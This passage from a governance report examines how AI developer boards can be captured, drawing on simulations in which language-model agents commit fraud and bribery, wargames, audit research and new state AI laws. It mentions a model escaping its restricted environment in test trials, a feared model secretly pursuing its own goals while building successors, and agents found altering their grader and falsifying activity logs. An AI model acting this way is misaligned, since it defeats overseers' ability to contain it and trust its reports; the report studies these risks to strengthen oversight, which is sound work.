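Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each of the transcripts' 28,112 segments for abuse of power, private benefit, concealment and harm to institutions. A run counted as a governance failure if even one segment scored above the thresholds. Severe corruption required a higher score and an offence from a core list that included bribery, fraud and conflicts of interest. The table gives the share of runs with any governance failure, followed by the share with severe corruption in brackets.

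| Model playing the agents | Concentrated executive | Elected parliament with labour bodies | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 75% (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (10%) | 10% (0%) | 80% (40%) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% (60%) | 70% (30%) | 90% (50%) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% (70%) | 100% (80%) | 90% (70%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
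| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% (80%) | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

The structure made a large difference for GPT-5 mini and Claude. Claude's agents failed in one of ten runs under the elected parliament and in eight of ten under separated branches. The structure made no difference for Qwen3.5 4B, since every run included severe corruption. Every run of the 9B model also counted as a governance failure, although the rate of severe corruption varied.

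S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except where a model is so capable that no structure can restrain it. Structure did matter more for GPT-5 mini and Claude, but the general claim depends on excluding the models that nearly always failed. Under the elected parliament, the failure rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model. Capability is also a doubtful explanation for the exceptions, because the two strongest models in the study had the lowest average failure rates. The small Qwen models may just be worse at following rules.

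The government with separated branches had the most formal checks, including courts, a legislature and auditors, but it did not do best, and Claude did worst under it. This is weak evidence against judging a company by the number of its oversight bodies, because the three structures differed in many other ways. The separated government had the most agents, and so perhaps the most chances for at least one of them to misbehave. The economies and the agents' duties also differed. Removing the political labels left a similar pattern for GPT-5 mini, but S P and Kumaraguru give no figures for that check.

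The evidence is weaker than the number of segments suggests, because the comparisons rest on 180 runs, with 8 to 12 for each combination of model and structure. If all the segments came from those runs, each run had about 156. In a check of 200 segments, human reviewers agreed with 82% of the judge's flags, and the judge had flagged 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. S P and Kumaraguru infer that the reported rates are slightly too low. That may be true of segments, but it need not be true of whole runs, because a single false alarm could turn a clean run into a failure.

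The study's main results also do not report regulatory capture separately, although it was one of the judge's 14 categories, and the two narrower measures exclude it. The researchers did not vary whether an overseer owed its position to the body it oversaw. They wrote a charter banning bribes and collusion, and say that light safeguards of this kind helped in some settings, but according to their appendix, they did not carry out the runs that would have compared individual safeguards.

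### People playing company leaders

Human players have faced a similar choice in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people played in four teams, two representing the United States and China and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team divided its research effort among projects and chose up to two other actions, such as lobbying a government or recruiting researchers. Teams could keep their plans secret.

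The company teams told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in their own research. Some ignored it until the last turns, and others tried to get governments to pay for it. At the end of almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy its most advanced system whether it wanted to delay, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

These players knew about the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players deployed the most advanced systems once they could, but in some games they agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had built those systems, and those games often ended better.

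Each company in the game was a single team, usually of two or three people, with no board. Nobody appointed anyone else or reviewed the team's decisions, so captured boards cannot explain the result. This suggests that competition alone can lead well-informed people to take a risk they have warned others about. A real board's approval of a hasty release therefore does not by itself show that the chief executive controls the directors.

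The game may exaggerate the effect. Its designers made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and gave each team conditions for winning. A team that waited on the last turn lost its chance to win and never saw the benefit of waiting, while a real company would still have customers, regulators and employees afterward. When a team deployed a system, a dice roll helped decide whether it was safe, and an unsafe system did no real harm to anyone.

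The evidence also consists mostly of the memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game, ran all 43 sessions and wrote the paper with a colleague. They filled in a record form for only 17 games. Their statement that no team delayed is specific enough to be credible, because a delay would have been memorable, but they give no counts for most of the other patterns.

With a small change, the game could test boards. Each company team could include one or two directors whose task was to protect the public and who could refuse a deployment. In half the games, the player acting as chief executive would choose these directors and could replace them.

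### Newer exercises

More recent simulations of corporate decisions have mostly focused on executives. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) introduced CEO-Bench, in which a language model reallocates a company's resources after hearing from simulated senior colleagues. These colleagues are not yet separate agents, and the benchmark has no human results for comparison.

A Cambridge experiment did include a board that could dismiss chief executives. It compared human and AI chief executives in a business game and ran from February to July 2024 with 344 participants, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research human vs AI CEOs*. Entrepreneur reports that the AI did better in most situations but worse when it faced unexpected shocks, and that a virtual board dismissed it sooner. The accounts do not suggest that any of the chief executives could influence who sat on the board.

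None of these exercises seems to have varied the independence of directors while keeping the evidence the same. The tools to do this exist, and the gap is due more to which questions researchers have chosen to ask than to technical limits.

### How far simulated boards resemble real ones

A language model playing a director has no real seat, fee or relationships with colleagues at stake, even if researchers write in the prompt that the chief executive will decide on its reappointment. If the model then votes with the chief executive, it may be reproducing descriptions of weak boards from its training data. Its vote could still be a good prediction of how a human director would behave, but researchers would need to compare it with people's votes to find out.

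So's experiment with a profit goal found that instructions can change what a model passes on. This sensitivity makes simulations useful for checking AI systems that companies use, including assistants that prepare board papers. It also makes simulations less reliable as models of people, because a small change of wording may alter the result. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* warns that some models are also biased towards conservative choices, which could make a simulated board look more careful than a human one.

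Simulated directors also read everything they are given. INSEAD's *Can AI boards outperform human ones* describes an experiment by INSEAD and Wharton researchers in which human and AI boards discussed the same business case. Stern's *Aye, robot* reports that six boards of human executives and one of chatbots worked from the same agenda. Evaluators rated the AI board significantly higher on decision quality and use of evidence. The human boards lost focus, went back over decisions and overlooked data.

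One AI board is too few to show that AI boards are generally better. But the contrast suggests that simulations may miss common ways real oversight fails. A chief executive can hide a bad result from tired directors by putting it on page 90 of an appendix. A model would probably read page 90, so a procedure that would fail with human directors could look safe in a simulation.

People and models can even react to a warning in opposite ways. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which both repeatedly chose between roads after receiving the same tip and warning. In one part, 240 people and 240 GPT agents played together in 24 groups for 40 rounds. Choosing a road is very different from approving a release, but the result shows that a simulation can get the direction of a human response wrong as well as its size. If directors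 and models responded as differently to a safety warning, a safeguard that helped a simulated board might make a real board's decisions worse.

Some evidence also supports using AI agents. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had people lead groups of AI agents and then groups of humans. They repeatedly assigned leaders to human groups at random to separate each leader's effect from the group's. How well leaders did with AI agents correlated strongly with how much they improved the results of human teams. Successful leaders asked more questions in both settings.

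That experiment studied real people and used AI agents only as their followers. It supports using models as the staff or managers whom human directors question, but gives less support to filling the board itself with models, as Mao and colleagues did.

GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are all older than the leading systems of late 2026, and newer models might detect more of the planted defects. If so, boards would approve fewer flawed proposals by mistake, but a captured director could still see a defect and vote for release.

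### An experiment that would test capture directly

A direct test would vary only the directors' dependence. Groups of seven people, ideally with board experience, would oversee a fictional AI developer for several rounds. Each round, every group would read the same test results and vote on a release. Some releases would have a serious defect, some would be sound, and others would have test results as ambiguous as the 3 breakouts in 20 trials. The chief executive would earn a bonus for every release, and each flawed release would reduce a donation to a charity that the board had a stated duty to protect.

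Directors would receive a fee for each round in which they kept their seats. In half the groups, the chief executive would decide who stayed. In the other half, a lottery would remove the same number of people, so both kinds of board would have equal turnover and experience. Economists have run a similar test on real auditors by changing who chose and paid them.

Before each vote, every director would privately estimate the probability that the release was defective, and would earn a little more for accurate estimates. These estimates would distinguish capture from ignorance. If many directors put the chance of a defect at 80% but still voted for release, and did so more often when the chief executive controlled their seats, that would be clear evidence of capture. If directors who depended on the chief executive instead gave lower estimates than directors chosen by lottery, their dependence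 would have changed their beliefs, as in cultural capture. If both kinds of board approved equally many defective releases, competition or poor understanding would be a better explanation.

In some rounds, the chief executive should want to delay a safe release. This would distinguish a captured board, which would agree to the delay, from a reckless one, which would launch. Other groups could receive only management's summary, or learn that a rival was about to release first. These variations would show whether dependence on the chief executive does more harm than a biased briefing or pressure from a rival, and whether the effects reinforce each other.

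The experiment would be affordable if the effect were large. If each board judged one flawed release, the researchers would need about 28 boards of each kind, or nearly 400 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 13% and 47% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 13% and 26% would require about 140 boards of each kind, or nearly 2,000 people. Having each board judge several flawed releases would reduce those numbers somewhat.

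AI agents could play the chief executive and the staff, and would behave more consistently from group to group than actors. The researchers could also run the whole experiment with models as the directors. If the models and the people responded to the changes in the same way, later studies could test new board rules on models first and use human participants only for the most promising rules.

Paying participants for an afternoon cannot reproduce the influence of ten years of friendship or a large shareholding. If such small stakes changed people's votes, that would be a good reason to worry about real boards, where the stakes are higher. A null result would not rule out capture on real boards, because it could still happen through ties that a laboratory cannot create.

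## Safeguards inside the company

Researchers have not yet tested which board rules best resist capture, so the argument for most internal safeguards is that each one closes a route to capture. All of these safeguards also rely on people whom management can try to influence.

### Choosing and protecting directors

If people outside management select the directors, a chief executive cannot fill the board with people who owe him their seats. A trust can select them, as at Anthropic, or a nonprofit parent can, as at OpenAI. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a special committee choose an oversight body's first members and that members then choose their own successors, so that the company cannot gradually change the body's direction. Management can still influence the choice, because few people understand both AI and corporate oversight, and outsiders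 may ask executives for names. Members who choose their own successors can also give one faction control of the body.

Fixed terms and protection from removal reduce a director's fear of losing her seat. A single long term works better than a short renewable one, because a director who wants another term must please whoever grants it. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for how a member decided a case. But these rules also keep a captured director in place. The Standard notes that staggered three-year terms, which Anthropic plans for the period after its founders, were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers. Large American companies have mostly moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. Staggered terms protect directors from pressure by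 any investor, including those who want more caution.

Directors who own no equity gain nothing when a launch raises the share price. A ban on directors owning equity should also cover options, stakes in the company's suppliers, and shares promised for after a director leaves. Even with such a ban, fees can still influence directors. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, two-thirds of a member's $15,000 came from attendance, so a company that decided how many meetings to hold would control most of that income.

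If the mission and commercial boards have no members in common, no director reviews the safety of her own business plan. Most of OpenAI's directors sat on both boards in early 2026. But directors who never attend commercial meetings may hear of plans late, and management decides how much to tell them. Giving a director a non-voting observer's seat on the commercial board, like Christiano's, reduces that problem.

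### Giving directors the means to refuse

A safety committee with its own staff, budget and advisers does not have to rely on management's summaries. Its analysts can read the test logs, ask for a test to be rerun or hire a specialist. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can delay information, bury it in long documents or use funding as leverage. Meta reduced the funding risk for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, by paying several years of funding into a trust in advance. Management can still capture the committee's staff if they come from product teams and expect to return there, or its advisers if they hope for larger contracts.

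The power to stop a release prevents management from simply ignoring the committee. It works best when the default is no release, meaning that management may launch a model only after the committee votes yes. A late report or a cancelled meeting then delays the launch, whereas it would help the launch if management could proceed unless directors objected. Schuett and colleagues point out that requiring a high quorum or majority can bias a body towards inaction, which under this default means towards caution. Executives can get round the default by calling a new model a minor update, or by asking the committee to approve a whole series of models in advance.

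A company can also require any executive who overrides a warning to sign a statement that describes the warning and explains why it does not justify stopping. Directors and the person who raised the warning receive the statement before the launch. This makes it harder to overrule people quietly and gives the committee a record to check if something goes wrong. But lawyers can reduce the reasons to a standard paragraph, and managers can avoid the requirement by discouraging staff from putting warnings in writing.

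A direct channel lets employees reach directors without going through their managers. Meta's planned procedure would not provide one, because its reports go to management. Someone outside management must receive the messages and decide which ones are urgent. The channel also needs protection against retaliation. Even if executives never read the messages, employees may stop writing if they see colleagues dismissed after talking to directors.

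### Ethics boards

An AI ethics board is a group that a company sets up to promote ethical conduct. Schuett and colleagues divide its design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

An ethics board may advise the directors, oversee releases, review the company's risk management or receive reports from whistleblowers. Its independence depends largely on its legal structure. An internal board consists of employees, who know the company well and can get information easily. However, senior management can disband it, and its members have little protection if they give unwelcome advice. An external board is a separate organisation under contract to the company. It is more independent but slower to learn what is happening, and few companies are likely to accept one with real power.

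Poor choices of members can quickly end a board. Google shut down its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. At Axon, nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Their resignations drew attention to the plan, but also removed most of the members who might have opposed later plans.

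The rules for decision-making cover voting, meetings and whether decisions bind the company. A board cannot respond to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks it to. An external board's decisions can be legally binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract. A developer that expected to earn billions from a launch might accept that liability. Resources include money, information and outside expertise. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to check important facts against several sources.

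One view is that an ethics board is an extra layer of defence that mostly repeats work others should already be doing. This duplication can be useful when the stakes are high, but other teams may become less careful if they expect the board to catch their mistakes.

In 2023, Meta, Microsoft and DeepMind all had some form of ethics board. Meta's could make binding decisions, but only about content on its social networks. The nearest equivalents in late 2026 are Anthropic's trust and the committees of directors at OpenAI and Anthropic.

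### Internal auditors

Directors also need to know whether they can trust the reports they receive. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that a permanent team of internal auditors should tell them. He uses a framework common in banking that divides responsibility for risk into three lines. The teams that build and sell the product manage its risks, and specialists such as compliance staff support and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report directly to the board. For example, if a chief risk officer tells directors that an AI model's risk is low, the head of audit might tell them that the method behind this rating is flawed.

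Auditors at a developer could ask why staff left out a particular test, sit in on discussions of ambiguous results, or check whether the company follows its own safety framework. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. At OpenAI, an auditor could have checked how many of the three disputed safety reviews had taken place.

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors who are formally independent. Managers might steer the audit plan away from a troubled project or control whether the head of audit is promoted. He recommends using outside auditors in addition to internal ones. Audits also cause friction and delay, and few people have expertise in both auditing and AI.

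Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare using in-house auditors with hiring an outside firm. In-house auditors know the company and can see sensitive material safely, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent, although it may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists. Staff who move from safety work into auditing should wait before they review controls they helped design.

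Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them, or the way people make decisions. Governance audits cost the least but can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers used them. Auditors normally examine high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, about three models would go through the release process between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks but gives more limited assurance.

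Using public information available in 2024, Schuett found no leading developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. Stelling and colleagues' comparison also gave developers low scores for internal audit, and Gomez and colleagues reported in December 2025 that there was still little evidence that anyone checks developers' governance as a whole. Listed companies normally have internal auditors, so Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic probably have people who check their financial controls, but these auditors may not examine safety tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may change this, because companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and report the results to the board.

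### What happened at banks with strong risk officers

Banks offer a partial test of such safeguards, because many appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli statistically combined six facts from each bank's public filings into an index of the strength of its risk management. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether he was an executive officer, whether he was among the five highest-paid executives, and how his pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli measured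 tail risk, a bank's exposure to large losses, as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. This measure averaged 4.7%.

From 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk about 5% to 13% lower the following year, depending on the statistical method. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Their tail risk in those two years was about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but this difference was no longer significant after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

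These results could be due to a bank's existing caution rather than its risk officer's influence. A cautious bank makes safer loans and also tends to give its risk officer a high rank and good pay. An aggressive bank that gave its risk officer the same rank and pay might take as much risk as before. Evidence from the Russian financial crisis of 1998 supports this explanation. Banks with large losses that year had weaker risk management afterwards than other banks, and did not strengthen it any faster. They seem to have had a lasting appetite for risk that the losses did not change.

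Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture. A higher score still went with lower risk. But a bank might become more cautious, then cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To allow for this, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. The results held, but this test works only if the changes at other banks affected a bank's later risk solely through its own risk management. That is open to doubt, because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face similar regulation. Ellul and Yerramilli think that caution and the risk officer both matter and are very hard to separate.

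The study also gives little guidance on which safeguard to copy. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with the quality of the board's committee, while over the longer period it was associated with the risk officer's relative pay. Neither measure alone was significant in comparisons of the same bank over time. Having a risk officer was not enough, since every bank in the sample had one by 2008. Risk management tended to be stronger at banks with more independent directors and weaker at banks with long-serving chief executives. The latter finding fits the earlier evidence that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive stays.

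### One warning, two committees

Both committees in this example are considering whether to launch the model that broke out of its restricted environment in 3 of 20 trials. The advisory committee meets when the chief executive asks it to, reads a summary written by his staff and makes a recommendation to the full board. The other committee has stop power, which means nothing launches until it votes yes. It also has two analysts of its own, who receive every test log automatically.

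| How the warning could be lost | Advisory committee | Committee with stop power |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer records only two of the three breakouts | Yes | Yes |
| Executives call the launch a minor update that needs no review | Yes | Yes |
| The engineer's manager holds the result back | Yes | No, the analysts have the log |
| The internal review panel lowers the risk rating | Yes | No, the analysts have the log |
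| The chief executive's staff soften the summary | Yes | No, the analysts write their own |
| The meeting takes place after the launch | Yes | No, the launch must wait |
| The analysts overlook the result among hundreds of others | No, it has no analysts | Yes |
| The committee misjudges or excuses the danger | Yes | Yes |
| The full board rejects the committee's advice | Yes | No, the committee decides |
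| Total | 8 | 4 |

If the warning has an independent 90% chance of surviving each point, it stops the launch 43% of the time when the committee can only advise, because it must survive eight points (0.9⁸). When the committee has the power to stop the launch, the warning must survive only four points and succeeds 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

If the chief executive has chosen the committee's members and they act on a warning only 20% of the time, the chance of stopping the launch falls to about 10% with the advisory committee and 15% with stop power. In this invented case, giving a captured committee stop power and staff adds only 5 percentage points, while replacing its members adds 33 even if it remains advisory. The calculation leaves out the chance that the full board would refuse a launch that a captured advisory committee had endorsed. With stop power, the decision depends on fewer people,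 so their independence matters more.

A committee with the power to stop a release could also hold up a safe product for months if the product team is right that the breakouts could never happen in a customer's setup. An advisory committee that made the same mistake would only be adding one opinion among several. Letting management reapply as soon as it has new test results would limit the delay.

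### Models that never leave the company

Both committees in the example act only when management proposes a launch. By then, the company's own staff may have used the model for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first operate inside the companies that build them, and that some may never reach the public. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, a developer's scarcest employees, would give the developer a large advantage that it may prefer not to share with competitors. OpenAI later hired and dismissed Mikita Balesni, one of the paper's co-authors.

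If directors review only public releases, the company doesn't have to consult them about a model it uses only internally. Such a model may also have fewer safeguards than a public version and much wider access to the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors. They also fear that a company could gain enormous power before governments notice. Both scenarios are predictions, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about how developers use their models internally. But the Hugging Face breach showed that a prototype can harm outsiders even if nobody plans to release it.

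Commercial pressure also applies to internal use. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. If that is right, directors who restricted internal use would be slowing the company's main project.

Stix and colleagues propose a dedicated team and an oversight board for internal use, with rules on who may use which system and for what. Before staff start using a powerful model, the company would write a document describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. If the oversight board's charter gives directors power over "releases" rather than "deployment", executives have more room to argue that internal use is exempt. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public release.

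To govern internal use, a board would need a current list of the models the company is using, including prototypes. For each model, the list would show which people and AI agents can use it, what it can change, and who can shut it down. Directors would also need test results from before internal use began, every exception to the rules, and a record of alarms, including those staff dismissed. OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and a board that saw only confirmed incidents would not have learned of that decision. Directors could judge how much the company depends on AI systems from figures on how much research and safety monitoring those systems do.

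Part-time directors cannot approve every new version of a model, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that even auditors could keep up with models that change so quickly before release. The board could more practically approve levels of access. Staff could then replace one model with another at the same level, but would need the committee's consent before letting any model train its successor or alter the software that monitors it. Executives could still expand a model's access in steps too small to need approval, so the committee's analysts should compare its current access with what the board originally approved, as well as with the previous month's access.

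## Checks from outside the company

A committee that has its own analysts and can stop a decision is still part of the company, so a captured board can replace the committee's members or cut its budget. An outside body independent of the board can have up to three powers: to see the evidence itself, to publish what it finds, and to stop the decision.

In the earlier example, a model broke out of its restricted environment in 3 of 20 trials. An outsider who sees the test logs can tell directors about all three breakouts even if management's summary left them out. That may be enough if the board was only uninformed. A captured board may release the model anyway, but if the outsider can publish, staff, customers and regulators will learn what the directors knew. Only an outsider with the power to stop the release can prevent it without anyone inside the company changing their mind.

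Suppose a captured board approves 80% of seriously flawed releases. An outside body that identifies 70% of such releases, and whose errors are independent of the board's, would cut that rate to 24% (0.8 × 0.3) if it could block a release. If it could only report to the same board, the rate might stay near 80%.

| Measure | See the evidence | Publish it | Stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audit, from 2028 | Yes | The company publishes a redacted report | No |
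| California's and New York's laws | Officials see what the developer reports | The developer publishes its own account | No |
| European Union (EU) rules for general-purpose models | Yes, regulators can demand documents and test models | In part | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit | Yes | Depends on the contract | No |
| The White House accord's outside auditor | Yes | Unclear | No |
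| An outside supervisor, proposed in October 2026 | Yes | Yes, in summary | Yes, if the company signs a contract |

The attorneys general of Delaware and California chose a different arrangement for OpenAI, leaving stop power with a committee of its directors.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The closest real-world comparison of dependent and independent checkers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose and paid those auditors.

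Under the old system, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants chose their own auditors and could look for a lenient one. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, roughly $480, for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

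The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and randomly assigned each of those plants an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose figures best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate earned 35,000.

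At plants under the old system, re-checks found 56% of readings within the legal limits, 29 percentage points fewer than auditors had reported. The gap was widest for some air pollutants. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% did. Most of the reported figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

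The new system, in which plants no longer chose and paid their auditors, cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, leaving a gap of roughly 5 percentage points. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). The improvement held when researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, so it did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

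Pollution at the plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator could act on the accurate reports it received, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment comes close to this report's test for capture. It changed the auditors' dependence while keeping the type of plant, the measuring methods and often the audit firm the same. Few studies of company boards can do this, because boards with more independent directors usually differ in other ways too.

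But the experiment changed several things at once, so Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees or re-checks. They do have non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. A law that copies only one of these changes may achieve much less. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

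Measuring danger from an AI model is harder than measuring smoke. Gujarat had legal limits and standard instruments, so a large gap between two readings was good evidence that one was false. For AI models, there is no agreed number of breakouts that counts as too dangerous. If a model's true breakout rate is 15%, a second team running 20 trials would see no more than one breakout about 18% of the time. Two honest teams could easily disagree, so paying auditors to match the re-check might punish the better team.

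The small number of developers is also a problem. Random assignment works well with hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, but with a few leading AI developers and perhaps a few qualified firms, an auditor would soon get the same client again and might hope for a job there. Re-checks would have to cover a sample of tests within each audit, because re-checking one annual audit in five would leave most false reports undiscovered. If a second team re-checked a random 20% of the tests, an auditor who had falsified ten tests would have an 89% chance of having at least one of those ten re-checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

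### What the laws require

Illinois has the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start a year later. They apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

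Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require on-site work and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the safety rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

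The law bans payment for a favourable result but includes none of the changes tested in Gujarat. An auditor who criticises a developer can still lose next year's contract, and the law's audit provisions do not require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. Illinois could keep a list of qualified firms, assign one to each developer and pay the firms from a levy on the industry. It could also hire a second firm to repeat some of the audit work.

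Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and the law's disclosure rules. They do not have to decide whether a model is safe. If a developer weakens its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the auditor then checks the weaker version. Under this law, Anthropic could have dropped its pledge to pause and still passed the audit.

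The three state laws otherwise have much in common. All of them require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports, and send risk assessments and incident reports to officials (DLA Piper, 2026). Illinois requires the framework to cover internal use as well as release, and developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use every three months. This gives officials some information about models that may never be released.

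| Law | Who picks and pays the outside checker | What reaches the board | Employees who report risks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Summaries of employees' reports every quarter | Anonymous channel and a state hotline | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | Employees' reports every quarter | Anonymous channel; can sue over retaliation | 1 January 2026 |
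| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No summaries of employees' reports | No protections of its own | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, under the code; the European Commission can also appoint experts | The code assigns risk oversight to a board committee or similar body | EU whistleblower law, plus the code's ban on retaliation | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

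Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites these requirements in describing Illinois's employee protections as stronger. Employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, while only the attorney general can enforce the AI law in Illinois and New York.

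Quarterly reports would give directors a source of warnings besides the chief executive. A captured board could ignore them, but its members would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known. However, someone in management may write the summaries. Illinois also defines a covered employee as someone responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify.

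SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. It does not list outside evaluators, so an employee who tells an evaluator about a danger may have less protection than one who tells an official. This matters more as companies invite evaluators in. OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed safety researchers was partly about communication with an outside evaluator.

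The incident rules also leave gaps. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition requires physical harm or a catastrophe that has already happened, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach did not cause harm on that scale.

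*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) relays a UN-appointed panel's finding that the agents altered the program grading them and falsified their activity logs. This behaviour might still have fallen under a clause on models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring. However, the clause applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

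Two California bills from 2025 proposed rules for those who check AI developers. Under SB 813, the state would designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. If developers could choose their certifier, they might look for the most lenient one, as the plants in Gujarat did. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A state would need such a register to assign auditors at random, though the register alone would not make them independent.

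The EU has the strongest outside power over AI developers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The power applies to models on the EU market, so it would not clearly reach a training run in California or a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Developers can also follow a voluntary code of practice, which is a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

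### Promises made in September 2026

When Amodei called for slowing the pace of AI progress, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would work inside the company, so they could follow a disagreement as it happened instead of reading about it months later. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach only for the week OpenAI had specified. An evaluator with continuous access could have asked why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

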